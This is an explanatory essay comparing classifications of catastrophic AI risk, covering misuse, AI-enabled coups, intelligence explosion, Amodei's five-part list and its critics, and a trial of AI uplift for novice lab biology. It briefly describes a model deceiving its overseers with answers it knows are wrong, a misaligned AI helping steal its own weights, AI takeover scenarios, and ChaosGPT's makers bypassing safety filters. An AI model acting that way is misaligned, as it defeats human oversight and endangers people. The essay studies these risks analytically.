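# Catastrophic misuse, AI-enabled coups and an intelligence explosion as categories of AI risk

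## Hazard, risk and the main ways AI risks are sorted

The harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do ranges from one unfair hiring decision to the deaths of millions of people. Researchers who study the most severe harms often discuss loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes in ways people can no longer correct. Three other scenarios often appear alongside it. In catastrophic misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause mass death or destruction. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize a state illegitimately. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the work of AI research, and years of progress take months or less.

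The terms used to compare these scenarios are inconsistent. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for published schemes that classify AI risks, and by the 2026 edition their database held 1,725 entries from 74 documents. They found the same word used for different problems, such as "privacy" for both a model leaking its training data and surveillance by a government. The documents also overlapped less than one might expect, with the average document covering 8 of the 24 categories the team used to sort the entries.

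### Hazard, threat model and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), illustrates the difference with a chemical plant. An explosion there poses a greater risk if the plant is in a crowded area. The chemicals in the tanks are the hazard, and they are the same in either location.

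Writers on AI often do not distinguish hazard from risk. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their AI risk database does not capture how likely or severe its entries are, so under a strict definition it would be a repository of hazards.

Published definitions of "hazard" also differ slightly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) follows safety engineering and defines it as a potential source of harm. Under Chin's definition, a model's ability to help make a biological weapon is a hazard even when nobody is using the model.

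Chin then divides the path to harm into hazard, event and consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with the relevant ability, the event is someone releasing the pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Filling in the steps between them produces a threat model, a step-by-step account of how harm comes about. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind build such accounts for misuse by asking what the AI system can do, who might attack with it, and what the attacker would do with the ability. Developers can use the answers to decide which abilities to test for.

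A threat model can also include probabilities. Suppose a route to disaster has three steps, and each has a one in ten chance of succeeding if the steps before it have succeeded. The whole route then has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, and a defence that halves the probability of any one step halves the total. For real hazards, these probabilities are hard to estimate reliably.

Chin dislikes the phrase "threat model" because a threat implies an attacker, and some harms from AI have none. The objection is fair, but the phrase works well enough as long as nobody assumes there is always an attacker.

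### Catastrophic and existential harm

"Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold. Chin defines it as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), defines it as harm that affects about 10% of the world's population and still allows recovery. That is about 800 million people today, over a hundred times Chin's figure. Another edition of the same textbook, *Risk Decomposition* by CeSIA (the French Center for AI Safety), uses a stricter definition that refers to threats to the *survival* of a tenth of humanity. Grey and Segerie give the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as a historical example. Those deaths were less than a tenth of the people then living, so the pandemic could meet Grey and Segerie's definition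 but not CeSIA's.

Deaths are one way to meet Chin's threshold, but its clause about political order also covers a seizure of power that kills few people, provided its effects reach far beyond one country.

Chin defines existential harm as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and treats it as a subset of catastrophic harm. Extinction is the obvious case, but Grey and Segerie also include a stable totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. CeSIA's formal definition is narrower because it requires either extinction or mass death that leaves the survivors unable to rebuild, yet the same page lists a permanent dystopia under global totalitarian rule as an example. Whether a coup that led to a lasting world dictatorship with few deaths would count as existential therefore depends on whether one follows CeSIA's definition or its example.

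Catastrophic and existential risks differ in practice because people can study a catastrophe and prepare for the next one, but would get no second attempt after an existential disaster. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers therefore conclude that preventing unlikely but irreversible outcomes deserves priority, alongside work on present harms. Others disagree about the balance.

### Four causes

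Writers on AI risk commonly trace harm to misuse, misalignment, accident or structural causes. Shah and colleagues use a version of this division because it groups dangers that call for similar defences.

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI by a person to do harm, as when a hacker has an AI system attack a country's critical infrastructure. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the harm goes against the developer's intent. Bengio and colleagues, who use the term "malicious use", do not. A company head who orders the company's own model to do harm is therefore a malicious user under Bengio and colleagues' definition, but falls outside misuse as Shah and colleagues define it.

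In *misalignment*, the AI system is at fault because it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind's example is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checking, even though it has information that they are wrong. "Knowingly" is meant very broadly here and covers even a bias that the system absorbed in training as a kind of instinct.

In an *accident*, neither the person nor the system aims to cause harm. For example, an AI system that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues call such cases "mistakes" and expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to prevent most of the severe ones.

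Elsewhere the word "accident" is used more broadly. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes accident risks as those from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", which would include misalignment. The word can also sound like an excuse. One reader commenting on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, first author of the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

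*Structural causes* are interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems. Competition is the standard example. Two companies would each like to test their new models for six more months, but both release early because each fears that the other will release first. Under Shah and colleagues' test, a harm has structural causes if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives the "flash crash" of 2010 as a historical case, in which trading algorithms from many firms interacted and erased more than a trillion dollars of US stock market value within minutes.

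The structural category covers risks that the older division into misuse and accident left out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, pointed to AI's possible effects on nuclear deterrence, where a new technology might unsettle the balance between states without anyone misusing it or any system failing. The nearest category in Bengio and colleagues' scheme is "systemic risks", such as disruption of the labour market. (European Union law uses that phrase differently, for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.) Grey and Segerie treat competition as an amplifier, which makes other hazards more likely or worse but need not do the harm itself. They also class accidents as an amplifier, so the schemes differ even on what counts as a cause.

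Reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to kill people, unless a safeguard prevents it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques that avoid this are possible in principle.

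### One blackout, sorted four ways

An author can sort AI risks by cause, by who acts, by whether anyone intends the harm, by mechanism or by outcome. The choice greatly affects how a case is classified. In one hypothetical case, an employee of an AI company uses its newest model to disable a power grid.

The model in this case is a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It works as an *agent*, meaning it pursues a goal through many steps, using tools, with little or no human oversight. The employee has copied the *model weights*, the numbers a model acquires in training and uses to compute its responses. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately. Some of the company's *safeguards*, the measures meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, don't apply to a private copy, because nobody at the company is monitoring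 what the employee asks of it.

In Slattery and colleagues' causal scheme, the actor behind a risk can be human, AI, or "other", which covers mixed or unclear cases. The blackout looks like a human act because the employee gave the order, but "other" is defensible if the agent found the weakness in the grid's software and chose when to strike. About a fifth of the entries they coded were classified as "other".

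Critch and Russell also sort by accountability but reach a different result, because the questions in their decision tree concern the creators of the technology. The company is a single organisation that expected the model to have a major effect on society and wanted no one hurt. The blackout belongs under "willful indifference" if the company foresaw a substantial danger and went ahead, and under "worse than expected" if it foresaw none. "Criminal weaponization" fits only if the employee counts as the creator. Responsibility for the same blackout can therefore fall on different parties under two schemes that both sort by accountability.

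Sorting by intent is less simple than it seems, because the same blackout can be classed as intentional or unintentional. It belongs with bioterrorism on the deliberate side if the employee meant to cause it. If the employee had ordered a drill on a simulated grid and the agent had acted on the real one by mistake, the harm would be unintentional. Slattery and colleagues found that 35% of the published entries were intentional and 35% unintentional, with the rest unspecified.

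Classified by mechanism, the blackout is a cyberattack by a highly capable system. Chin separates cases where a model succeeds at something people do not want from cases where it fails at something they do want, and the blackout belongs to the first group. An AI system that breaks into a grid without any human order belongs there too, because the employee's role does not affect the classification.

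Sorting by outcome classifies the attack by the blackout it caused. The OECD lists the disruption of critical infrastructure as a harm in its own right, so the attack falls in the same category as the accidentally overloaded transmission line. When sorting by severity, CeSIA places a cyberattack on one country's power grid among "destructive" risks, which rank below catastrophic ones. That placement assumes the attack leads to nothing worse than a blackout, but if the employee cut the power so that accomplices could take over the government, the outcome is a coup.

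Each of these placements points to different defences, and none of them is the correct one. A company that sorts risks by who acts will restrict which employees can access the model weights, one that sorts by mechanism will test its models for hacking ability, and a government that sorts by outcome will buy generators for hospitals. Critch and Russell judge a classification by whether it reveals new risks or suggests useful interventions. They illustrate this with a joke taxonomy that divides harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which covers every case but does neither.

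Cases that fit more than one category are hard to place in any scheme. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help steal its own weights, which is both misalignment and misuse. They state that their four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.

Catastrophic misuse, AI-enabled coups and an intelligence explosion, the three hazards listed with loss of control, are hard to group together for similar reasons. Slattery and colleagues classify weapons and cyberattacks under malicious actors, but they put the centralisation of power, their closest entry to a coup, under socioeconomic harm. An intelligence explosion would depend on AI's ability to develop AI, which they list among the dangerous capabilities of AI systems, under a third heading. Misuse is something people do, a coup is something they might achieve through misuse, and an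 intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI development that might harm no one directly. It is an open question whether the three are hazards of one kind, and whether the list is complete.

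## A five-part list from 2026 and the lists before it

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei sorted the dangers of advanced AI into five groups. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he was describing risks that his own products could create. Catastrophic misuse is one of the groups, and coups fall mostly within another. An intelligence explosion is not on the list, although he assumes something close to one from the start.

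### A country of geniuses

Amodei begins by defining the level of AI he has in mind, which he calls "powerful AI". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person working remotely can do at a computer, and can work on one task for days or weeks without help. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The machines that trained it can then run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or as a team. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

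He then takes the phrase literally. Suppose that around 2027 a country of 50 million people appeared somewhere in the world, all of them far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and that they took ten mental steps for every one that anybody else took. The national security adviser of a major state would have to assess this country, and Amodei thinks the adviser should worry about five things:

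- Autonomy. What does the country want, and could it dominate the world through weapons, hacking, persuasion or manufacturing?
- Misuse for destruction. If the country follows orders, could terrorists use some of its people to do far more damage than they could alone?
- Misuse for seizing power. If a dictator or a rogue company built the country and controls it, could that owner dominate everyone else?
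- Economic disruption. If the country is peaceful, could it still cause mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth by being so productive?
- Indirect effects. Could the rapid changes that follow from its new technology destabilise the world?

The comparison works because governments already ask most of these questions about foreign powers. An official who has never thought about machine learning knows what it means to worry about a rising state's intentions, or about who might hire its soldiers. Amodei concedes that the comparison has a weak point, because the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to alien in their motives, a wider range than any human population has.

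### Setting the dangers aside one at a time

The questions form a sequence. When Amodei turns from autonomy to destruction, he supposes that developers have solved the autonomy problem. The geniuses do as people tell them, and individuals and organisations everywhere can rent a few. A terrorist would need that obedience, so the order of the list fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's worry that better alignment can make misuse easier.

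When he turns to the seizure of power, he supposes that one government or company controls the entire country, where before many customers each rented a small part of it. This question doesn't require that anyone has prevented bioterrorism, only that the country obeys whoever controls it, which he has already assumed. By contrast, he does set aside every security danger before he asks about the economy, and he supposes that people have dealt with everything else too before he asks about indirect effects.

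This makes the argument hard to dismiss all at once. A reader who is sure that AI systems will always obey can set aside the question about autonomy but still has to answer the other four. The questions are not ranked, though, since Amodei lists destruction before seizing power but says that seizing power probably deserves substantially more worry.

Real governments would face these dangers at the same time, a point he returns to at the end of the essay. Building AI slowly enough to keep it under control could let authoritarian states get ahead, and an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state.

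### Why destruction and seizing power are separate

Both kinds of misuse involve people giving harmful orders to an obedient AI system, but Amodei lists them separately because the actors and aims differ. An actor who wants to seize power must gather enough strength to overcome everyone else, so the main concern is actors who are already powerful or are closest to the technology. Destruction takes much less strength when an attack is easier to carry out than to defend against. In those cases, the danger grows with the number of possible attackers. Most of these are individuals and small groups, some of whom have the motive for mass killing but have so far lacked the ability.

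The separation matters because the risks call for different defences. Anthropic runs a filter that blocks answers that would help someone make a biological weapon, but a government that owned the datacenter and the model could switch such a filter off. Amodei proposes other measures against powerful actors, including refusing to sell advanced chips to China, limiting what democracies may do with AI at home, and watching AI companies closely.

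"Misuse for seizing power" covers more than AI-enabled coups. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors that worry him. The party already governs China and doesn't need a coup there, but he fears that AI would make its rule nearly impossible to overthrow and help it dominate other countries. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second, undemocratic countries with large datacenters third, and AI companies fourth.

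Amodei comes closest to discussing coups in the strict sense when he writes about democracies. Repression has always required many people to carry out orders, and some of them refuse. He worries that one person or a handful could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, a danger he describes as too few "fingers on the button".

Amodei classes another way of gaining power as economic disruption because it works through money, not force. If a small group owns most of an automated economy, ordinary citizens lose the leverage that comes from being needed as workers, and the wealthy may in effect control government policy. Amodei estimates that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US output in the Gilded Age. A similar share today would be about $600 billion, and he puts Elon Musk's wealth at roughly $700 billion. This concentration of power doesn't require anyone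 to break a law, so it is not a coup, even if citizens end up with as little say as they would after one.

A state that used AI to develop a pathogen and killed millions of people abroad would not fit either kind of misuse well. Its aim would be destruction, but Amodei's discussion of destruction concerns individuals and small groups. He leaves state actors to the discussion of power, where he writes mainly about conquest and repression.

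### Faster AI research as a premise

Early in the essay, Amodei reports that AI writes much of the code at Anthropic and is already substantially speeding up work on the next generation of models. He thinks that in as little as one or two years, one generation of AI may build the next by itself. This is the central mechanism of an intelligence explosion, but he brings it up to explain why powerful AI could arrive soon. For the rest of the essay, he assumes a decent chance that it arrives within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few.

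Amodei returns to this loop when he discusses seizing power. He argues that the leading country could use its AI to design better AI, extend its lead and become difficult to catch, which he calls a "runaway advantage". This is his reply to the hope that rival countries with comparable AI would keep each other in check. Self-accelerating progress amplifies the risk here, as it does in his discussion of jobs, where faster AI development leaves workers less time to adapt.

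The list does include a technology explosion. Under indirect effects, Amodei considers a century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade, which he expects to be hugely positive but also hard to absorb. He doesn't ask a corresponding question about the speed of AI research, so he offers no set of defences against it.

He does not explain the omission, but his view of what governments could do may account for it. In January 2026 he considered it untenable to stop AI development or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought democracies could only slow down slightly, using a lead of a few years to build more carefully. An adviser who believes this would take fast AI progress as given and see the dangers as the part people can still influence.

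### Two lists from 2023

The idea of self-accelerating AI is much older than any of these lists. Critch and Russell credit the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1966 warned of machines that improve themselves rapidly until people lose control of them. The idea nevertheless has a minor place in lists of AI dangers from 2023.

That spring, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not explain how AI might cause such a disaster, but two papers that year described possible ways.

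*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, divides the dangers by their source. In *malicious use*, people set out to cause harm. In an *AI race*, competition pushes countries and companies to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them. *Organizational risks* are accidents at the places that build and run AI, and the paper's precedents include Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle. *Rogue AIs* are systems that people fail to control. These four sources correspond closely to the four causes that Shah and colleagues used two years later.

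Hendrycks and colleagues put concentration of power under malicious use, as a "top-down" form of misuse by governments and companies, in contrast to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. In the route they describe, a well-meaning government that fears AI-assisted terrorism expands surveillance and restricts powerful AI to a trusted minority, then goes too far, and a totalitarian regime becomes entrenched. AI would also help the regime last, because the regime would need fewer willing officials, and the death of a dictator, which has often given opponents their chance, would matter less if AI systems carried on the leadership. Nobody has to seize power suddenly in this scenario, so it covers only part of what a coup involves.

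Their "malicious use" also differs from catastrophic misuse. They discuss cyberwarfare under the AI race, as part of a military arms race, while malicious use includes deliberately releasing an AI agent that then acts on its own. Their example is ChaosGPT, an open-source project that appeared a month after the language model GPT-4 was released. Its makers bypassed the model's safety filters and instructed it to "destroy humanity". It compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but it wasn't capable of more. A successful version would have been a rogue AI in the ordinary sense, even though a person would have produced it intentionally.

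Hendrycks and colleagues mention an intelligence explosion in a paragraph on automated AI research, within their discussion of the AI race. They imagine an AI system that does world-class AI research. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, and each works 100 times faster than a person. In theory, the copies would do the work of a million researchers, and the authors suggest they might produce many decades' worth of progress in a few months. The authors worry that AI would then advance faster than people could manage or regulate it.

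Placing the paragraph there implies that companies would automate their research for the same reason they automate other work, to avoid being overtaken by rivals who do, and that coordination between rivals would reduce the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues considered failure to coordinate and stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Nearly three years later, Amodei also complained about commercial competition, but he wanted democracies to win the race against autocracies. The lists therefore differ on more than labels, since Amodei's treats a race between countries as partly a defence, while the earlier list treats it as a source of danger.

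### Sorting by criminals and states

Critch and Russell wanted a list with no gaps, so they borrowed fault tree analysis from safety engineering. Each branch of the tree is a question whose possible answers cover every case. If no unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology, the harm comes from *diffusion of responsibility*. If there is such a group, the type depends on what the group expected. Two of these types, *worse than expected* and *willful indifference*, came up in the blackout case. A third, *bigger than expected*, covers technology whose creators foresaw no major impact on society. Intended harm is *criminal weaponization* if the creators are private and *state weaponization* if they act on behalf of a government.

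The tree's last distinction depends only on who the actor is. It classes a private group that builds an AI system to kill at random as criminal weaponization, along with one that builds a system to install a dictator. Amodei would put the first group under destruction and the second under seizing power. A coup from inside the state is harder to place in the tree. If a general has army engineers build a system to overthrow the government they serve, they hold government posts but are hardly acting on the government's behalf, so either answer to the tree's question is defensible.

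Critch and Russell separate criminals from states because the two call for different remedies. Against criminals they suggest obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that people can run it but cannot remove its safety check. The mathematically rigorous methods were still too inefficient to use in 2023. Obfuscation might also stop states without strong AI laboratories, but capable states can build their own systems. For those states, they propose AI tools that help negotiators reach agreement and ways for rivals to share control of powerful systems, though they say any single attempt is unlikely to succeed.

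This scheme has no separate type for an intelligence explosion, but one of the fictional stories that Critch and Russell use as illustrations contains a small version of the loop. Companies adopt AI software that does managers' work, and one firm develops an engineering version that can upgrade the management software. Automated companies come to trade mostly with each other. By the time people realise that these companies are using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down easily. Critch and Russell classify the story under diffusion of responsibility. A single company that automated its own research would fall under a different type, depending on what its leaders had expected.

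### The four lists side by side

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the fewest main headings of the four: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions. Its definition of malicious use would cover both a terrorist attack and a coup by the head of an AI company. None of the headings concerns the speed of AI research.

| List | Catastrophic misuse | AI-enabled coup | Intelligence explosion |
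|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use, with cyberwarfare under AI race | Closest match is concentration of power, under malicious use | Automated AI research, under AI race |
| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Criminal or state weaponization | No separate type; criminal or state weaponization would fit | No separate type; mentioned as history |
| Amodei, 2026 | Misuse for destruction | Part of misuse for seizing power | A premise, and a reason why one country's lead could grow |
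| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Malicious use | No separate heading; malicious use would fit | No separate heading |

All four lists have a clear place for misuse. Only Amodei's has a main heading for seizing power, and none has one for an intelligence explosion. That may be because rapid AI progress harms nobody until something else goes wrong, so it has no natural place in a list sorted by cause or by culprit. Alternatively, the lists may be incomplete.

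### Objections to the essay's framing

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the gap is serious and that Amodei "buries the lede". He argues that a country of geniuses would immediately start improving AI, and would soon solve robotics and make better use of its computing power. He therefore thinks that asking how such a country behaves over several years is mostly the wrong question, because people would already have passed the point of no return by then. He agrees with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the essay covers only modest gains in ability and implicitly assumes that progress mostly stops there. Mowshowitz gives powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and is not predicting that all this will happen sooner than Amodei expects.

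The essay's snapshot is enough to support its warning. If a country of 50 million geniuses would already be the gravest security threat in a century, officials should act, and the case would only be stronger if the country kept improving. The snapshot supports the essay's remedies much less well. Amodei wants to start with laws that make companies disclose what they find, then add stricter rules over the coming years as evidence accumulates. If AI research sped up enough to fit years of progress into months, legislators would have to gather the evidence and act on it within those same months.

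Mowshowitz also doubts that the five questions are as separate as they look. If the country could take over the world, whoever controlled it could too, so autonomy and seizing power depend on the same abilities. He thinks a country that merely traded peacefully would come to control a growing share of the world's resources, which would amount to an AI takeover without an attack. The questions do overlap, but they still help to identify who ends up in charge. Economic disruption is the least distinct of the five, because it stays separate from the others only as long as people keep owning and directing what the AI systems earn.

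Other complaints are about tone. Mowshowitz thinks "autonomy risks" is too polite a name for AI systems taking over and everyone dying, and that it makes the danger easy to ignore for readers who would rather not listen. Amodei is blunter in the text under that label, where he writes about AI systems that exterminate humanity.

Amodei also rejects the view that advanced AI will inevitably seek power. He argues that its proponents wrongly assume an AI system with one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up many humanlike motives in training. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the pessimistic view, replied that the number of goals makes no difference. He said writers describe a machine that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain, and a machine that wanted a hundred different things would have the same reasons to gain power. This is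 a good answer on the number of goals, but Amodei also argues that training can shape how a model goes about its tasks, and Yudkowsky's reply does not settle whether that would hold back a very capable system.

Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that the burden of proof has moved. In 2023 Anthropic held that people should act as if the situation might be very dangerous until they had sufficient evidence that it was not. In the essay, Amodei says much more significant action should depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. He argues that laws also bind people who doubt the risks and may be right, and that heavy rules without evidence provoke a backlash. This explains why he would move slowly on regulation, but it does not show that the evidence would arrive in time.

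Mowshowitz calls it "curious" that Amodei ranks AI companies only fourth among the actors who might seize power. Amodei admits that the subject is awkward for someone who runs an AI company, and says companies rank lower because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. But he also says that people should worry about the actors closest to AI, and the companies that build it are the closest.

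## Catastrophic misuse: what trials and developers' tests show

Few people want to kill on a huge scale, few have the skill to do it, and hardly anyone has both the motive and the skill. The case for taking catastrophic misuse seriously starts from the worry that AI could give the skill to people who already have the motive.

### Motive and skill

Amodei suspects that people with the skill to release a plague are less likely to want to. They probably have a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. He acknowledges exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski (the "Unabomber") and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of these attackers used a contagious agent, and Amodei's explanation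 is that even they could not make or obtain one.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would release a plague if they could, that one in 100,000 has the skill, and that the two traits are unrelated. Out of 8 billion people, 8,000 have the motive, but the expected number who also have the skill is 0.08, so there is most likely nobody with both. If AI gave the skill to everyone with the motive, the number of potential attackers would rise from roughly zero to 8,000 without anyone becoming more violent.

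Amodei worries mainly that a model could guide an average person through a process lasting weeks or months, helping to fix problems along the way much as technical support does for a computer. He is less worried about a chatbot revealing some secret fact.

People outside the AI companies reason similarly. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* raises the concern that AI agents could lower the practical barriers that have historically kept people with malicious intent from gaining biological capability. It acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own or releasing a pathogen. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, also singles out biological weapons and cyberattacks as near-term dangers, partly because the barriers to their spread are falling, but considers war the biggest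 threat overall.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that a person who could carry out a biological attack with AI's help might still not want to. The attack could infect the attacker, it's hard to aim at particular people, and it takes months of careful work, which demands more patience than most disturbed individuals have. He replies that terrorists with an ideology can be very patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were, and that even a rare motive has to arise only once. He would still bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible.

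No experiment can measure how many people would attempt mass murder, so researchers have concentrated on skill. Specifically, they measure *uplift*, which is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools such as a web search.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment on uplift in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters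 that normally block dangerous answers, so the trial measured how much they could help a novice in the absence of those safeguards.

The participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus (of a type not known to cause disease) and measure RNA. They received no training, only an objective for each task, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

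Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered success at all three central tasks (cells, DNA assembly and virus production) as their main measure. Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) succeeded at all three, compared with five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI users' success rate to the other group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

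The AI group appeared to do better on other measures. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and AI users succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that pooled the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 85%. This analysis was *post hoc*, meaning that they had not planned it in advance. Such results deserve less trust because researchers can choose among methods after seeing the data. They tried several other models and got broadly similar pooled estimates, which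 reduces this concern.

The trial was also too small for the success rates that resulted. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds, so it cannot rule out an effect of that size.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that, by Anthropic's measurements as of mid-2025, models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial included Claude Opus 4, the model whose release prompted Anthropic to introduce stronger protections. The trial's interval for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling. Anthropic may have measured different tasks, so its measurements and the trial's result could both be right, but the trial is a reason to doubt that the higher figure applied to novices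 doing laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's familiarity with them keep improving. The results do show that, in mid-2025, models that scored high on biology tests gave beginners little practical help. This was partly due to the users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. People who used AI more heavily did no better at the cell task.

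### What 1.4 could mean over five steps

Making a weapon takes many steps, so a modest advantage at each step could compound into a large advantage overall. Suppose an attack needs five independent steps, each with a 30% chance of success without AI. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about one in 410. If AI multiplies the chance at each step by 1.4, to 42%, the chance of completing all five rises to 0.42⁵, or about one in 77. AI has then multiplied the overall chance by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4.

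The uncertainty grows in the same way. At the bottom of the trial's interval, five steps give 0.74⁵, or about 0.2, so AI would reduce the attacker's chance of success by almost four-fifths. At the top, they give 2.62⁵, or about 123, so AI would make success more than a hundred times as likely. A range that includes both outcomes is too wide to base a policy on.

The simple calculation probably overstates the effect. Hong and colleagues estimated the multiplier for the three central tasks together and got 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Compounding 1.4 over three tasks would have given about 2.7. One likely explanation is that the tasks were not independent. A careful participant does well at all of them, so the people who complete a whole sequence tend to be those who needed AI least. A high success rate without AI also limits the multiplier. More than 55% of the internet group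 succeeded at the cell task, so even a perfect assistant could have multiplied that rate by only 1.8.

The calculation still shows why small effects matter. A regulator would be wrong to dismiss a 1.4-fold advantage as trivial if an attacker could use it at every stage.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Many biologists doubt that AI could turn a beginner into a bioterrorist, because laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down. The low completion rates in the trial seem to support this view, but a later review of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations makes the evidence less clear.

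*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, working with the research organisation RAND, re-examined the DNA task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 AI users as requesting the right pieces, but only 12 went on to succeed, so the problem appeared to be in the laboratory work. However, many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with both the right pieces and the right method. The success rate at the laboratory stage was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%.

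Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They infer that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is plausible, but the 41% is probably inflated, because the people who chose correctly may have been more capable to begin with. Rodriguez and colleagues also accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed in the lab anyway.

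Another reply to the sceptics is that they treat different skills as one barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the basic skills, which many people already have. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

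The trial supports part of this argument. The internet group did much better than the researchers had expected at growing cells, a skill that experts often say must be learned from a mentor. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three central tasks, even after eight weeks in a laboratory that someone else had stocked and paid for. People may find basic skills easy to learn individually but hard to combine.

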